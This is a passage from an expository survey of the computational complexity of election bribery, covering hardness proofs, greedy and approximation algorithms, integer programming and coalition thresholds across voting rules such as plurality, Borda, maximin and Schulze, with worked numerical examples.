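Questions of this form make up the class DP, which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced. A question is in DP if its answer is yes exactly when the answer to one NP question is yes and the answer to another is no. Here the two NP questions are "Is the margin at most *k*?" and "Is the margin at most *k* − 1?" A DP-complete question is one of the hardest in the class. DP contains all of NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either.

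Reisch and colleagues proved that the exact question is DP-complete for cup elections, Copeland's rule and Schulze's rule. Schulze's rule uses the leads in pairwise contests. If one candidate beats another by 8 votes to 5, the lead is 3. A chain of candidates, each of whom beats the next, is as strong as its smallest lead. A candidate wins if his or her strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. In the thirteen-vote cycle, Peter leads Paul by 3, Paul leads James by 5 and James leads Peter by 1. Peter's chain to James, through Paul, has strength 3, and James's chain back has strength 1. Peter's chain to Paul also has strength 3, and Paul's chain back, through James, has strength 1, so Peter wins.

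The proof for Schulze's rule starts from the DP-complete problem of deciding, given points joined by lines, whether the smallest set of points that touches every line contains exactly *k* points. Reisch and colleagues turn this problem into an election with a winner *c*, a challenger *p* and extra candidates who represent the lines. For *k* = 6, *c* leads *p* directly by 30 and also has a chain of strength 22 to *p* through each line candidate. The strongest chain from *p* back to *c* consists of five leads of 12.

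Each point corresponds to five votes that a briber could usefully change. Changing one of them lowers the direct lead of *c* over *p* by 2, raises four of the five leads in *p*'s chain by 2, and weakens the chains through the lines that touch that point by 2. Five well-chosen changes lower the direct lead from 30 to 20 and raise every lead in *p*'s chain from 12 to 20. But *p* draws level with *c* and joins the winners only if every chain through a line has also fallen from 22 to 20, which happens only if the points for the five changed votes together touch every line.

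The margin is therefore 5 if five or fewer points can touch every line, 6 if the smallest such set has six points, and more than 6 if it has seven or more. Deciding whether the margin is exactly 6 therefore also decides whether the smallest set has exactly six points. Deciding whether the margin falls in a given range is no harder than deciding whether it equals a given number. For example, the margin is between 10 and 20 exactly when it is at most 20 but not at most 9.

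Two runs of a fast method for the decision version would settle the exact question, so DP-completeness does not rule out a fast method if P = NP. But unless NP = coNP, DP-completeness means that some correct statements of the form "the margin is exactly *k*" have no short proof that is quick to check. A list of *k* votes to change can show that the margin is at most *k*, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it is at least *k*.

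## Computing the minimum for a favoured candidate

### Taking votes from the leader

Under plurality, a greedy algorithm, which makes the most promising move at each step without planning ahead, finds the constructive minimum. It repeatedly moves one vote from a current winner to the favoured candidate until the favoured candidate wins. Faliszewski and colleagues used this algorithm to prove that the decision version is in P.

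In the 29-vote election, the first five changes all move votes from B to C:

| Changes so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

After five changes, A and B are tied for the lead, and the sixth change takes a vote from A. C then has as many points as B, which is enough if co-winners count as winners. If ties are broken alphabetically, B still wins, so C needs a seventh change.

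Greedy methods often miss the best solution, so this one needs a proof. Suppose that *k* greedy changes have not yet made C a co-winner. C then has 4 + *k* points, and some rival Y has at least 5 + *k*. Each time the method took a vote from a rival, that rival had at least as many points as Y, so it had at least 5 + *k* before the change and at least 4 + *k* after it. The method therefore never reduced a rival below C's present score, and every vote it took was needed to bring the rivals down to that score. Y still has too many points, so the rivals must lose more than *k* votes in total, and no other choice of *k* changes could have worked.

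The same reasoning gives a formula. If the favoured candidate starts with *s* points and the rivals with *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the constructive minimum with co-winners is the smallest *k* for which

max(0, *s*₁ − *s* − *k*) + max(0, *s*₂ − *s* − *k*) + … ≤ *k*

The left side counts the votes that rivals must lose once the favoured candidate has gained *k*. For C and *k* = 5, A must lose one vote and B six, for a total of seven, which is more than *k*. For *k* = 6, only B must lose votes, and it must lose five, which is less than *k*, so the minimum is six. The formula uses only the vote totals, so binary search finds the smallest *k* quickly even for millions of voters.

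A similar method works for veto. Faliszewski and colleagues repeatedly pick a voter who ranks the favoured candidate last and change that vote so that the candidate with the fewest last places is ranked last instead. In the 29-vote election, C has 25 last places, B has 4 and A has none. The first four changes bring A level with B, and the next twelve go to A and B in turn. After 16 changes, A and B have 10 last places each and C has 9, so C wins. After 15 changes, C would still have 10, while A and B would share 19, so one of them would have at most 9 and beat C. C therefore needs 16 changes under veto, compared with six or seven under plurality.

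### Why approval voting is harder

In approval voting, one ballot can support several rivals at once. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery under this rule is NP-complete by reducing exact cover by 3-sets to it. Exact cover by 3-sets is the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. For example, among the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, the first two form an exact cover of the numbers 1 to 6.

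The reduction creates a favoured candidate *p* and one candidate for each element. Suppose there are 3*t* elements and *q* sets of three elements each, so that an exact cover must consist of *t* sets. Each set becomes a voter who approves of its three elements. Further voters each approve of a single element, with just enough of them to give every element *q* + 1 approvals. Another *q* − *t* voters approve only of *p*. The briber may change *t* votes, and co-winners count as winners.

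The three sets in the example produce 19 voters:

| Number of voters | Candidates approved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3 for each of these candidates | only 1, only 5 or only 6 |
| 2 for each of these candidates | only 2, only 3 or only 4 |
| 1 | only *p* |

Each numbered candidate has four approvals and *p* has one. Two changes can raise *p* to three at most, so all six rivals must lose an approval. No ballot approves of more than three rivals, so the two changed ballots must approve of three each, with none in common. The ballots for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} meet this condition. If both voters approve only of *p* instead, all seven candidates have three approvals and *p* is a co-winner. Changing the ballots for {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} would leave candidates 5 and 6 ahead with four.

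If the first set were {1,2,4}, no two of the three sets would cover all six numbers, and two changes would not be enough. Three changes would be, because *p* would then have four approvals and no rival has more. In every election built this way, the minimum is *t* if an exact cover exists and *t* + 1 if it does not. Deciding between these two numbers is NP-complete, so the proof leaves open whether a fast method can come close to the minimum.

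The problem is difficult because the briber must put every rival behind the favoured candidate, and each ballot supports a particular group of rivals. Under plurality, a ballot supports only one candidate, so the votes taken from one rival are separate from those taken from another. Under approval voting, a ballot that approves of the strongest rival may be a poor one to change, because its other approvals go to rivals whom other changes already put behind the favoured candidate.

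Faliszewski and colleagues also studied a version that avoids this difficulty by counting each approval added or deleted instead of each ballot changed. The briber can then treat every rival separately. For each possible final score of *p*, one adds up the approvals that *p* must gain and those that each rival must lose, then picks the smallest total. This takes polynomial time. In the example, the best plan is to add three approvals for *p* and delete none.

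### Where the line falls for scoring rules

The counterpart of *k*-approval is *k*-veto, which gives one point for every position except the last *k*. Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, sorted both families by the difficulty of bribery when *k* is fixed and the number of candidates can grow:

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
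| *k*-approval | in P | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| *k*-veto | in P | in P | in P | NP-complete |

The proof for 3-approval adapts the one for approval voting. Each voter must now approve of exactly three candidates, so Lin adds filler candidates to use up the remaining approvals. The ballots that raise the elements to equal scores now approve of two elements and a filler, and every ballot that approves of *p* also approves of two other candidates.

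With 2-approval, each ballot can be drawn as a line between two points that represent candidates. Choosing ballots to change is then closely related to the edge cover problem, which is finding the smallest set of lines that touches every point. Fast methods solve this problem, even if some points need more than one line. When each ballot links three candidates, a line can no longer represent it, and the problem becomes one of covering elements with sets.

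The problem becomes hard one step later for *k*-veto than for *k*-approval because the most useful ballots to change are those that veto *p*. Changing one removes its vetoes from *p* and *k* − 1 other candidates, so *p* gains on everyone except those *k* − 1. Such a ballot links two rivals under 3-veto, as under 2-approval, and three under 4-veto.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, extended the classification to all pure scoring rules. A rule is pure if its list of points for *m* candidates always results from deleting one entry in its list for *m* + 1 candidates. They proved that bribery is in P for the following rules and NP-complete for all others:

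- 1-approval and 2-approval;
- 3-veto;
- rules that deduct points only for the last two places, with a deduction for last place at least as large as the one for second to last (this includes veto and 2-veto);
- the rule that gives two points for first place, none for last place and one for every place in between.

Two rules count as the same here if multiplying all points by a positive number or adding a constant to them turns one rule into the other, since neither operation affects who wins. They also count as the same if they differ only for finitely many numbers of candidates.

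The complexity of bribery depends on more than the number of rivals that a ballot links. The last rule amounts to adding a point for first place and deducting one for last place. If the deduction is two points instead, bribery becomes NP-complete, although a ballot still singles out only two candidates. Bribery is also NP-complete when first place earns two points and second place earns one, but it is easy when each earns one point, which is 2-approval.

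Hemaspaandra and Schnoor found the same division for the problem of making a candidate win by deleting at most *k* votes. This is surprising, because a briber must also choose what to replace the removed votes with. But bribery is more sensitive to small changes. For example, under the rule that deducts two points for last place and one for second to last, bribery is in P but becomes NP-complete if some voters refuse all bribes. Deleting votes remains easy even if some votes cannot be deleted.

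### Borda

Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues proved in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections* (2008) that bribery is NP-complete for Borda, even when all voters have the same weight and price. Their proof uses a version of exact cover in which every set has four elements and every element belongs to exactly three sets. With *n* elements, there are 3*n*/4 sets, and an exact cover uses *n*/4 of them.

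As before, each element becomes a candidate and each set becomes a vote. Each vote ranks the four elements of its set first, then a block of *n*⁴ filler candidates, then the other elements, then a second block of fillers, and finally *p*. An element in the set therefore gets over *n*⁴ more points from this vote than an element outside it. Extra votes keep the fillers from winning without changing the point differences between *p* and the elements.

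The briber may change *n*/4 votes. The best replacement vote ranks *p* first, the fillers next and the elements last. Brelsford and colleagues chose the sizes of the two blocks so that *p* catches up with an element only if the briber changes at least one of the three votes that rank that element near the top. Each vote has four elements near the top, so *n*/4 changes can cover all *n* elements only if the sets corresponding to the changed votes do not overlap. The briber therefore succeeds exactly when there is an exact cover.

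Their paper also contains an approximation result for a different quantity, the largest improvement in *p*'s lead that a briber can buy on a fixed budget when voters charge different prices. The lead is *p*'s score minus the strongest rival's, and may be negative. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an improvement polynomially related to the best one. This rules out guaranteeing the square root of the best improvement (1,000 points when 1,000,000 are possible), the cube root or any other fixed root.

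The proof uses elections in which each vote representing a set costs one unit and every other vote costs more than the whole budget. If an exact cover exists, the briber can afford it and the lead improves greatly. Otherwise, at least one element keeps all its high positions, and the lead improves very little.

The result does not limit how well a fast method can approximate the smallest number of votes that must change. In the problem of Brelsford and colleagues, a plan cannot exceed the budget, even slightly, but when minimising the number of changes, a plan with slightly more than the minimum is a good approximation.

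### Coming close to the minimum

For *k*-approval, a simple method changes at most twice the minimum number of votes. Each step takes any voter who does not approve of *p* and replaces one of that voter's approved candidates with *p*, until *p* wins. This narrows the gap between *p* and every rival by at least one point per step. Changing one vote narrows a gap by at most two points, so if the minimum is *k*\*, the largest initial gap is at most 2*k*\*, and the method stops after at most 2*k*\* steps.

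Choosing voters carelessly can nearly double the number of changes. In the 29-vote plurality election, C needs six changes to become a co-winner. But if the method first changes all ten of A's votes to C, C has 14 votes and B still has 15, so C needs an eleventh change.

*Approximating Bribery in Scoring Rules* (Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, 2018) gives a method with a much smaller error when the minimum is large. If *k* changes are enough, the method finds a plan with at most *k* + Õ(√*k*) changes. The extra term Õ(√*k*) is at most √*k* times a constant and some power of the logarithms of the numbers of voters and candidates. The method makes random choices, so it has a small chance of failing.

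The method covers *k*-approval, Borda and many other scoring rules. *Approximating Weighted and Priced Bribery in Scoring Rules* (Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, 2019) describes the two families of rules for which its proof works. In the first, points are whole numbers and the highest score does not grow with the number of candidates. In the second, the average score for the places below first is smaller than the first-place score by at least some fixed percentage. Borda belongs to the second family because that average is about half the top score. The paper also extends the method to voters with different weights and prices.

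The method first solves an easier problem in which the briber may change fractions of votes. The briber might change 0.3 of one ballot and give a rival half of a second place and half of a third. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution that satisfies a list of linear conditions, solves this problem quickly. The fractional minimum is never larger than the true one, because every plan that changes only whole votes is also allowed in the fractional problem.

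Next, the method turns the fractions into probabilities. If the solution changes 0.3 of a vote, the method bribes that voter with probability 0.3. It then solves a second linear program to find fractional new ballots for the voters it has picked. Every new ballot ranks *p* first, but the places below still have to become a proper ranking. Suppose the fractions for three rivals are:

| | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
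|---|---|---|---|
| X | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Y | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Z | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The table is the average of two proper rankings, X > Z > Y and Y > X > Z, so the method can pick each with probability ½. Rounding each entry separately could put two rivals in the same place. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every table of this kind, with rows and columns that each add up to one, is a weighted average of proper rankings. For *r* rivals, *r*² rankings are always enough, even though there are *r*! possible ones.

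After these random choices, each candidate's score is likely to be close to its value in the fractional solution, because many independent errors largely cancel. The typical error in a sum of *k* independent terms grows like √*k*, which explains the square root. If *p* is still slightly behind, the method bribes more voters to close the gap.

The hidden logarithms matter in practice. In the 2019 proof, the last step may add about √*k* × (ln *N*)³ voters, where *N* is the number of voters times the number of candidates. With 1,000 voters, ten candidates and *k* = 100, that is about 7,800 extra voters, far more than the election has. Even with 100 million voters and ten candidates, the extra term is smaller than *k* only when *k* exceeds about 79 million. Below that, the simple method has the better guarantee for *k*-approval, so the proven advantage applies only to enormous elections. Keller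 and colleagues describe their bounds as loose, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

Approximation is easier in some other cost models. In *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery*, Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat (2019) studied shift bribery with prices that depend on how far *p* moves up. For scoring rules, their method gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost in polynomial time, although the running time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks. The idea is simplest for Borda when each upward step costs one unit. Every step gives *p* a point and takes one from a single rival, so a plan with *k* steps takes only *k* points from all the rivals together. If 10% above the minimum is acceptable, fewer than ten rivals can be so far ahead that they must be handled individually. The method deals with these rivals exactly and uses the extra 10% of steps to pass the rest.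 For Copeland's rule, the paper gives evidence that no fast method gets anywhere near the lowest cost in general.

### Few candidates and many voters

The hardness results for scoring rules with equal voters all need the number of candidates to be able to grow. If it is fixed, the number of possible rankings is fixed too, and only the number of voters who leave and join each ranking matters. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that one can try every combination of these numbers. With *m* candidates there are *m*! rankings, so there are at most about *n* to the power 2 × *m*! combinations for *n* voters. This is a polynomial in *n*, but the exponent is 12 with three candidates and 48 with four. Even with three candidates, 29 voters give more than 10¹⁷ combinations.

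They also describe a method that avoids this search by writing the problem as an integer program. An integer program asks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions, often while making some total as small as possible. Number the rankings from 1 to *m*!, and let *N*(*i*) be the number of voters who cast ranking *i*. The variable *x*(*i*, *j*) is the number of voters whose ballot changes from ranking *i* to ranking *j*, and *x*(*i*, *i*) is the number who keep ranking *i*. The program is:

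- make the sum of all *x*(*i*, *j*) with *i* ≠ *j* as small as possible;
- every *x*(*i*, *j*) is a whole number and at least 0;
- for each *i*, the sum of *x*(*i*, *j*) over all *j* equals *N*(*i*);
- for each rival *c*, *p* has at least as many points as *c* after the changes.

The third line says that every voter either keeps the old ranking or moves to exactly one new one. The last line is linear because the number of ballots that end up with ranking *j* is the sum of *x*(*i*, *j*) over all *i*, and each such ballot gives every candidate a fixed number of points. Under Borda with three candidates, if *T*(ABC) is the final number of ballots that rank A > B > C, and so on, the condition that C has at least as many points as A is

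2*T*(CAB) + 2*T*(CBA) + *T*(ACB) + *T*(BCA) ≥ 2*T*(ABC) + 2*T*(ACB) + *T*(BAC) + *T*(CAB)

A second condition compares C with B in the same way. In the 29-vote election, the 11-vote plan found earlier sets *x*(BAC, CBA) to 11 and leaves the other 18 votes unchanged.

If fractions were allowed, 10.5 changes would be enough, because C could tie with both rivals at 29 points. Linear programming finds such fractional solutions quickly. Integer programs are NP-hard in general because their variables must be whole numbers.

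Here, however, the number of variables depends only on the number of candidates. In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra proved that, for any fixed number of variables, a polynomial-time method can decide whether an integer program has a solution. Faliszewski and colleagues apply his theorem to the decision version, in which the sum in the first line must be at most *k*, and binary search on *k* then finds the minimum. The number of voters appears only in the constants *N*(*i*) and *k*, so the method remains fast, in theory, when the input records a million identical ballots as a single number.

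The number of variables is (*m*!)², which grows very quickly:

| Candidates | Rankings | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 |
| 6 | 720 | 518,400 |

Faliszewski and colleagues say that Lenstra's method is unattractive in practice. The number of arithmetic steps grows only in proportion to the size of the input, but the constant of proportionality is very large. The number of candidates affects only this constant, whereas in the search through all combinations it affects the power of *n*. Problems with such methods are called fixed-parameter tractable. Dušan Knop, Martin Koutecký and Matthias Mnich showed in 2017 that shift bribery under Copeland's rule is also fixed-parameter tractable when there are few candidates, although it is hard when other natural quantities, such as the number of shifts, are small.

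Some rules need more than one integer program. Kemeny's rule elects the candidate at the top of the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairs of candidates as possible. For *p* to win, at least one ranking with *p* at the top must agree with the voters at least as much as every other ranking does. The linear conditions in an integer program must all hold, so they cannot directly require that at least one of several conditions holds. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore write a separate program for each ranking with *p* at the top, two for three candidates and six for four. *p* can win with *k* changes if any of these programs has a solution.

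Dodgson's rule is harder because each candidate's score is itself a minimum number of swaps. Faliszewski and colleagues could write an integer program for giving *p* at most a certain score, but not for making *p* win. For a fixed number of candidates, they solve the second problem by trying all combinations of changes, which takes polynomial time only if the input lists every ballot separately.

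They also suggest a variant of Dodgson's rule that elects the candidate who needs the fewest changed votes, rather than the fewest swaps, to become a Condorcet winner. The winner is easy to compute for a fixed number of candidates, even if the input lists each ranking only once. They conjecture that bribery is not easy under this rule.

### Coalitions and seat thresholds

In many parliaments, no party wins alone, so a briber may care more about which parties can form a government together. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Aumann and Kraus, 2025) studies elections in which each party's share of the seats equals its share of the points, without rounding to whole seats. There may be a threshold, such as 5% of all points, below which a party gets no seats and its points no longer count. The briber wants a given coalition to reach a target share of the seats. In a second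 version, one preferred party must also hold a given share of the coalition's seats.

One example uses plurality with 100 voters. Party X has 35 votes, Y has 15 and Z has 50, and the briber wants X and Y to hold at least half the seats between them. They already do if there is no threshold, but a 20% threshold excludes Y's votes and leaves X with 35 of the 85 that count, or about 41%.

If each changed vote costs one unit, the minimum is five. Moving five voters from Z to Y lifts Y to the threshold and gives the coalition 55% of the seats. Strengthening X alone would take eight changes, because X and Z start 15 votes apart. Moving five voters from X to Y instead gives the coalition exactly 50% of the seats, a gain even though its total number of votes stays the same.

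Prices can change which plan is best. If X's voters cost $1 each and Z's cost $2, the cheapest plan moves five voters from X to Y, for $5. X then holds 60% of the coalition's seats. If the briber also wants X to hold at least 61%, the cheapest plan moves three voters from X and two from Z, all to Y. This costs $7 and leaves X with 32 votes, Y with 20 and Z with 48.

Barr and colleagues compare four cost models: the unit cost used for the constructive minimum, a price for each voter, swap bribery, and a version of shift bribery in which any coalition party can move up. The results are the same whether or not there is a preferred party:

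| | One unit per changed vote | A price per voter | A price per swap | Upward shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no threshold | in P | in P | in P | in P |
| Plurality with threshold | in P | in P | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda, no threshold | in P | in P | NP-hard | in P |
| Borda with threshold | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For plurality with a threshold, their method for the first two cost models first decides whose votes to take away, then where to send them. It goes through the parties one at a time, building a table of the lowest cost for each combination of freed votes and votes that still count. A party that drops below the threshold contributes no votes to the second count, so the table can record the sudden loss of all its seats. The table has a polynomial number of entries because neither count can exceed the number of voters.

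Without a threshold, bribery for a coalition is easy under Borda, even though bribery to elect a single candidate is NP-complete. The coalition needs only a large enough total, so it does not matter how the other parties divide the remaining points. Every Borda ballot hands out the same number of points, so the coalition's gain from changing one vote does not depend on the other changes, and it is largest when the coalition's parties move to the top. If there is no preferred party and each change costs one unit, the briber can start with the votes that gain the most. With a threshold, the scores of individual parties also matter. The briber may have to raise several small coalition parties over the threshold with the same few ballots, or push several opposing parties below it.

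## Computing the minimum against a disfavoured candidate

To make a candidate win, a briber must get that candidate ahead of every rival, but to stop a candidate *d* from winning, the briber needs only one rival to finish ahead of *d*. That rival doesn't have to win, since *d* still loses if a third candidate ends up with even more points.

### One rival at a time

For scoring rules, this makes the destructive minimum easy to compute. Xia gives a method that takes each rival *c* in turn and ignores all the other candidates. The best replacement for any vote ranks *c* first and *d* last, since no other ranking gives *c* a larger advantage over *d*. If first place earns *s*₁ points and last place earns *s*ₘ, replacing a vote in this way lets *c* gain on *d* by

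(*s*₁ − *s*ₘ) − (points the vote now gives *c* − points it now gives *d*)

The method sorts the votes by this gain and changes those with the largest gains until *c* passes *d*. It does the same for every other rival and returns the smallest number of changes.

In the 29-vote election under Borda, B wins with 40 points to A's 39 and C's 8. If B is the disfavoured candidate, the gains are:

| Present vote | Number of votes | A's gain on B | C's gain on B |
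|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| B > A > C | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| C > A > B | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A is one point behind B, so a single change with a gain of 3 is enough. C is 32 points behind. Eight changes with a gain of 4 bring C level, but B wins the tie alphabetically, so C needs a ninth change to pass B. The destructive minimum is the smaller of 1 and 9, which is 1. (Xia counts a tie as success, because B is then no longer the sole winner. C would need eight changes under that convention.)

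C needs 11 changes to win the election but only nine to pass B. After nine of B's voters switch to C > A > B, C has 26 points and B has 22, but A wins with 39. This is enough for a briber who only wants B to lose, but one who wants C to win must also get C past A.

The method always finds the minimum because the gains are additive, so no set of *k* changes can help *c* more than the *k* changes with the largest gains, and because *d* loses exactly when at least one rival gets ahead. With 20 candidates and a million votes, the work amounts to sorting the votes 19 times.

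The method works for every scoring rule, including those for which the constructive form is NP-complete, such as Borda and, as Lin showed, 3-approval. In both forms, one changed vote affects several candidates, but in the destructive form the briber can ignore these side effects because the other candidates' scores cannot help *d* win.

Approval voting shows the same contrast. Changing a ballot to approve only of *c* has a gain of 2 if the ballot approved of *d* but not *c*, 1 if it approved of both or neither, and 0 if it approved of *c* but not *d*. In the 19-ballot example built from exact cover, candidates 1 to 6 had four approvals each. If ties go to the lowest number, candidate 1 wins. When a voter who approves only of candidate 1 switches to candidate 2, candidate 2 wins with five approvals and candidate 1 drops to three. This one change is enough whether or not an exact cover exists,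 whereas making *p* a co-winner takes two or three changes.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra had already used the rival-by-rival idea in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010), for approval voting and for the rule that elects a Condorcet winner or nobody. Under the second rule, *d* loses if even one rival ties *d* in a pairwise contest. Their methods remain fast even if the attacker can also add candidates and add or delete voters. They point out that constructive bribery is NP-complete for both rules.

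### Bucklin and plurality with runoff

Two other rules need more complicated methods. In the simplified form of Bucklin's rule that Xia uses, a candidate's score is the smallest *t* for which more than half of the voters rank that candidate in their top *t* places. The candidate with the lowest score wins. In the 29-vote election, 15 voters rank B first, so B's score is 1. A's score is 2 and C's is 3.

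For each rival *c* and each *t*, Xia's method counts the changes needed for more than half of the votes to rank *c* in the top *t* places and no more than half to rank *d* in the top *t* − 1. The score of *c* is then at most *t* and that of *d* is at least *t*, so *d* is not the sole winner. Some changes help with both conditions, and the method uses those first. It only needs to try *t* up to half the number of candidates, rounded down, plus one. With that many places counted in each vote, at least one candidate must appear in more than half of the votes, so the winner's score cannot be higher. In the example, one change is enough. If one of B's voters switches to A > C > B, B has only 14 first places and ties with A at a score of 2.

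Under plurality with runoff, *d* can lose by missing the runoff or by losing it. Take this election with 100 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| Left > Centre > Right | 36 |
| Centre > Right > Left | 20 |
| Centre > Left > Right | 5 |
| Right > Centre > Left | 39 |

Left and Right reach the runoff, and Right wins it by 59 to 41. There are three ways to defeat Right:

- Nine voters can switch from Right to Left. The runoff is then tied at 50 to 50, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects Left.
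- Seven voters can switch from Right to Centre. Right and Centre then have 32 first places each, and Right loses the tie for the second place in the runoff.
- Six voters can switch from Left to Centre. Centre then has 31 first places to Left's 30 and takes Left's place in the runoff. Centre beats Right there by 61 to 39.

The last plan changes the fewest votes, even though all of those votes already rank Right last. Sorting votes by how much they help *d* would miss this plan.

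Xia's method checks for each *k* whether *k* changes are enough. It first tests whether moving *k* votes from *d* to the two strongest rivals can bring both level with *d*. If not, *d* is certain to reach the runoff, and the method looks for a rival *c* who can also reach it and win. It tries every possible ceiling *l* on the number of first places each remaining candidate can have. A candidate with more than *l* first places must lose the excess to *c*, preferably through votes that rank *d* above *c*, because each of these also improves *c*'s margin against *d* by two. Any remaining changes take votes from *d*. The plan works if *c* ends up with at least *l* first places and at least draws with *d* in the runoff. In the example, six changes work with Centre as *c* and a ceiling of 30 for Left. There are few enough rivals, ceilings and values of *k* to try every combination.

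### Where the destructive form is hard

Xia's results for the margin of victory also apply to the destructive minimum against a current sole winner:

| Rule | Are *k* changes enough? | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, approval voting, Bucklin, plurality with runoff | in P | exact answer is easy |
| Maximin | NP-complete, but in P for any fixed *k* | within a factor of 2 |
| Copeland | NP-complete, but in P for any fixed *k* | within a factor of order log *m* |
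| Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs | NP-complete even for *k* = 1 | no ratio below 2 unless P = NP |

The constructive form is NP-complete for the same four rules, and planning even one change is again hard under instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs. The result for Copeland's rule was not entirely new, since Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues had proved in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) that both forms of bribery are hard for it, whatever fraction of a point a draw is worth.

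The four hard rules differ in what makes them hard. Under maximin and Copeland, once a briber has chosen a rival *c* and a set of voters, each new vote should rank *c* first and *d* last, since this gives *c* the best possible score and *d* the worst. The only difficulty is choosing the voters. If *k* is fixed, the briber can try every set of *k* voters in polynomial time, but this quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 voters, there are about 166 million sets of three and more than 10²³ sets of ten.

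Under instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, the order of the other candidates in a new vote can also decide whether *d* loses. Even if only one vote may change, there are *m*! possible rankings for it. Xia proves that the problem is hard by reducing single-voter manipulation to it.

The proof for maximin uses exact cover by 3-sets again. Suppose there are 18 elements, so an exact cover has six sets, and the briber may change six votes. The candidates are *c*, *d* and the 18 elements. Each set becomes a vote that ranks *d* first, then the 15 elements outside the set, then *c*, then the three elements in the set. Extra votes adjust the pairwise contests so that *d* leads *c* by 11 votes and each element by 15, and each element leads *c* by 11.

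One change moves a lead by at most 2, so six changes move it by at most 12. At worst, *d* will lose to *c* by one vote, while every element will still lose to *d* by at least three. Therefore only *c* can catch *d*, and to do so *c* must not lose any contest by more than one vote. Every element's lead over *c* must then fall from 11 to 1, which takes five changes to votes that rank the element above *c*. So at most one of the six changed votes may rank a given element below *c*. If the briber changes votes that represent sets, no two of these sets may overlap, so the six sets of three cover all 18 elements. Changing the extra votes does not help, because each ranks more than three elements below *c*.

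In this proof, the briber still only has to help one rival catch *d*. But a candidate's maximin score depends on its worst pairwise contest, so *c* can improve its score only by gaining on all 18 elements. Under a scoring rule, *c* could catch *d* without gaining on anyone else.

Reisch and colleagues found a similar obstacle in knockout cups. Their proof, like the one for Schulze's rule, starts with points joined by lines and the problem of finding the fewest points that touch every line. Each line becomes two candidates, *e* and *p*, who meet in the first round, with *e* ahead by one vote. A briber who wants the current winner to lose needs one of the *p* candidates to reach the later rounds. But any *e* who survives the first round beats the *p* candidates of all other lines and then loses to a stronger candidate, which leaves the winner unchanged. Every *e* must therefore lose its first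 match. Changing the vote that represents a point reverses the result of the match for every line touching that point, so *k* changes are enough only if *k* points touch every line.

### Approximating the hard cases

For maximin, a simple method never changes more than twice the minimum number of votes. Suppose *d*'s score is *g* points above that of the strongest rival, *c*. Changing one vote can lower *d*'s score by at most one and raise *c*'s by at most one, so at least *g*/2 changes are necessary. The method is to take the pairwise contest in which *d* has the least support, pick *g* voters who prefer *d* in that contest, and change their votes so that *c* comes first and *d* last. This lowers *d*'s score by at least *g*, while *c*'s score does not fall, so *d* is no longer the sole winner.

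In the thirteen-vote cycle, Peter has a maximin score of 6 and Paul has 5, so *g* is 1. Peter's worst contest is against James. If one Peter > Paul > James voter switches to Paul > James > Peter, Peter's score falls to 5 and Paul's rises to 6. The method finds the true minimum here, but it can use more changes than necessary when well-chosen changes would raise *c*'s score as well as lower *d*'s.

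For Copeland's rule, Xia first computes a lower bound on the number of votes that must change. Changing *t* votes moves each pairwise lead by at most 2*t*. For each rival *d*, Xia finds the smallest *t* for which *c* would catch *d* if all of *c*'s and *d*'s contests moved this far in *c*'s favour. The smallest such *t* over all rivals is the lower bound. A real change may affect only some of these contests, because the voter may already rank *d* below some opponents. But some vote always ranks *d* above at least half of the candidates *d* beats. A second vote ranks *d* above at least half of the rest, and so on, so four votes are enough for eight candidates. The method does the same for the candidates who beat *c*, and repeats both steps *t* times.

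The factor is 2(log₂ *m* + 1), with the logarithm rounded to a whole number. Xia considers this good in practice because most political elections have few candidates. But even with four candidates the factor is 6, so the method might return 600 when the minimum is 100.

Xia concludes that no fast method for instant-runoff voting or ranked pairs has an approximation ratio of 2 unless P = NP, because such a method could be used to tell whether the margin is 1. The argument works for every ratio below 2 but not for 2 itself, since a method with that ratio could return 2 whether the margin is 1 or 2.

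### Can preventing a win be harder than securing one?

The destructive problem can be harder than the constructive one when there are too many rivals to run a constructive method for each. Dorn and colleagues studied elections of this kind, in which voters choose among combinations of options. The voters describe their preferences with CP-nets, which are short lists of conditional preferences such as "wine with fish, beer with meat".

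In one example, Alice's favourite meal is fish, rice and wine, while Bob and Charlie both want fish, chips and beer. Bob prefers beer if the fish comes with chips, but wine if it comes with rice. If a briber persuades Bob to prefer rice to chips, his favourite meal becomes the same as Alice's, and fish, chips and beer loses the plurality vote by 2 to 1.

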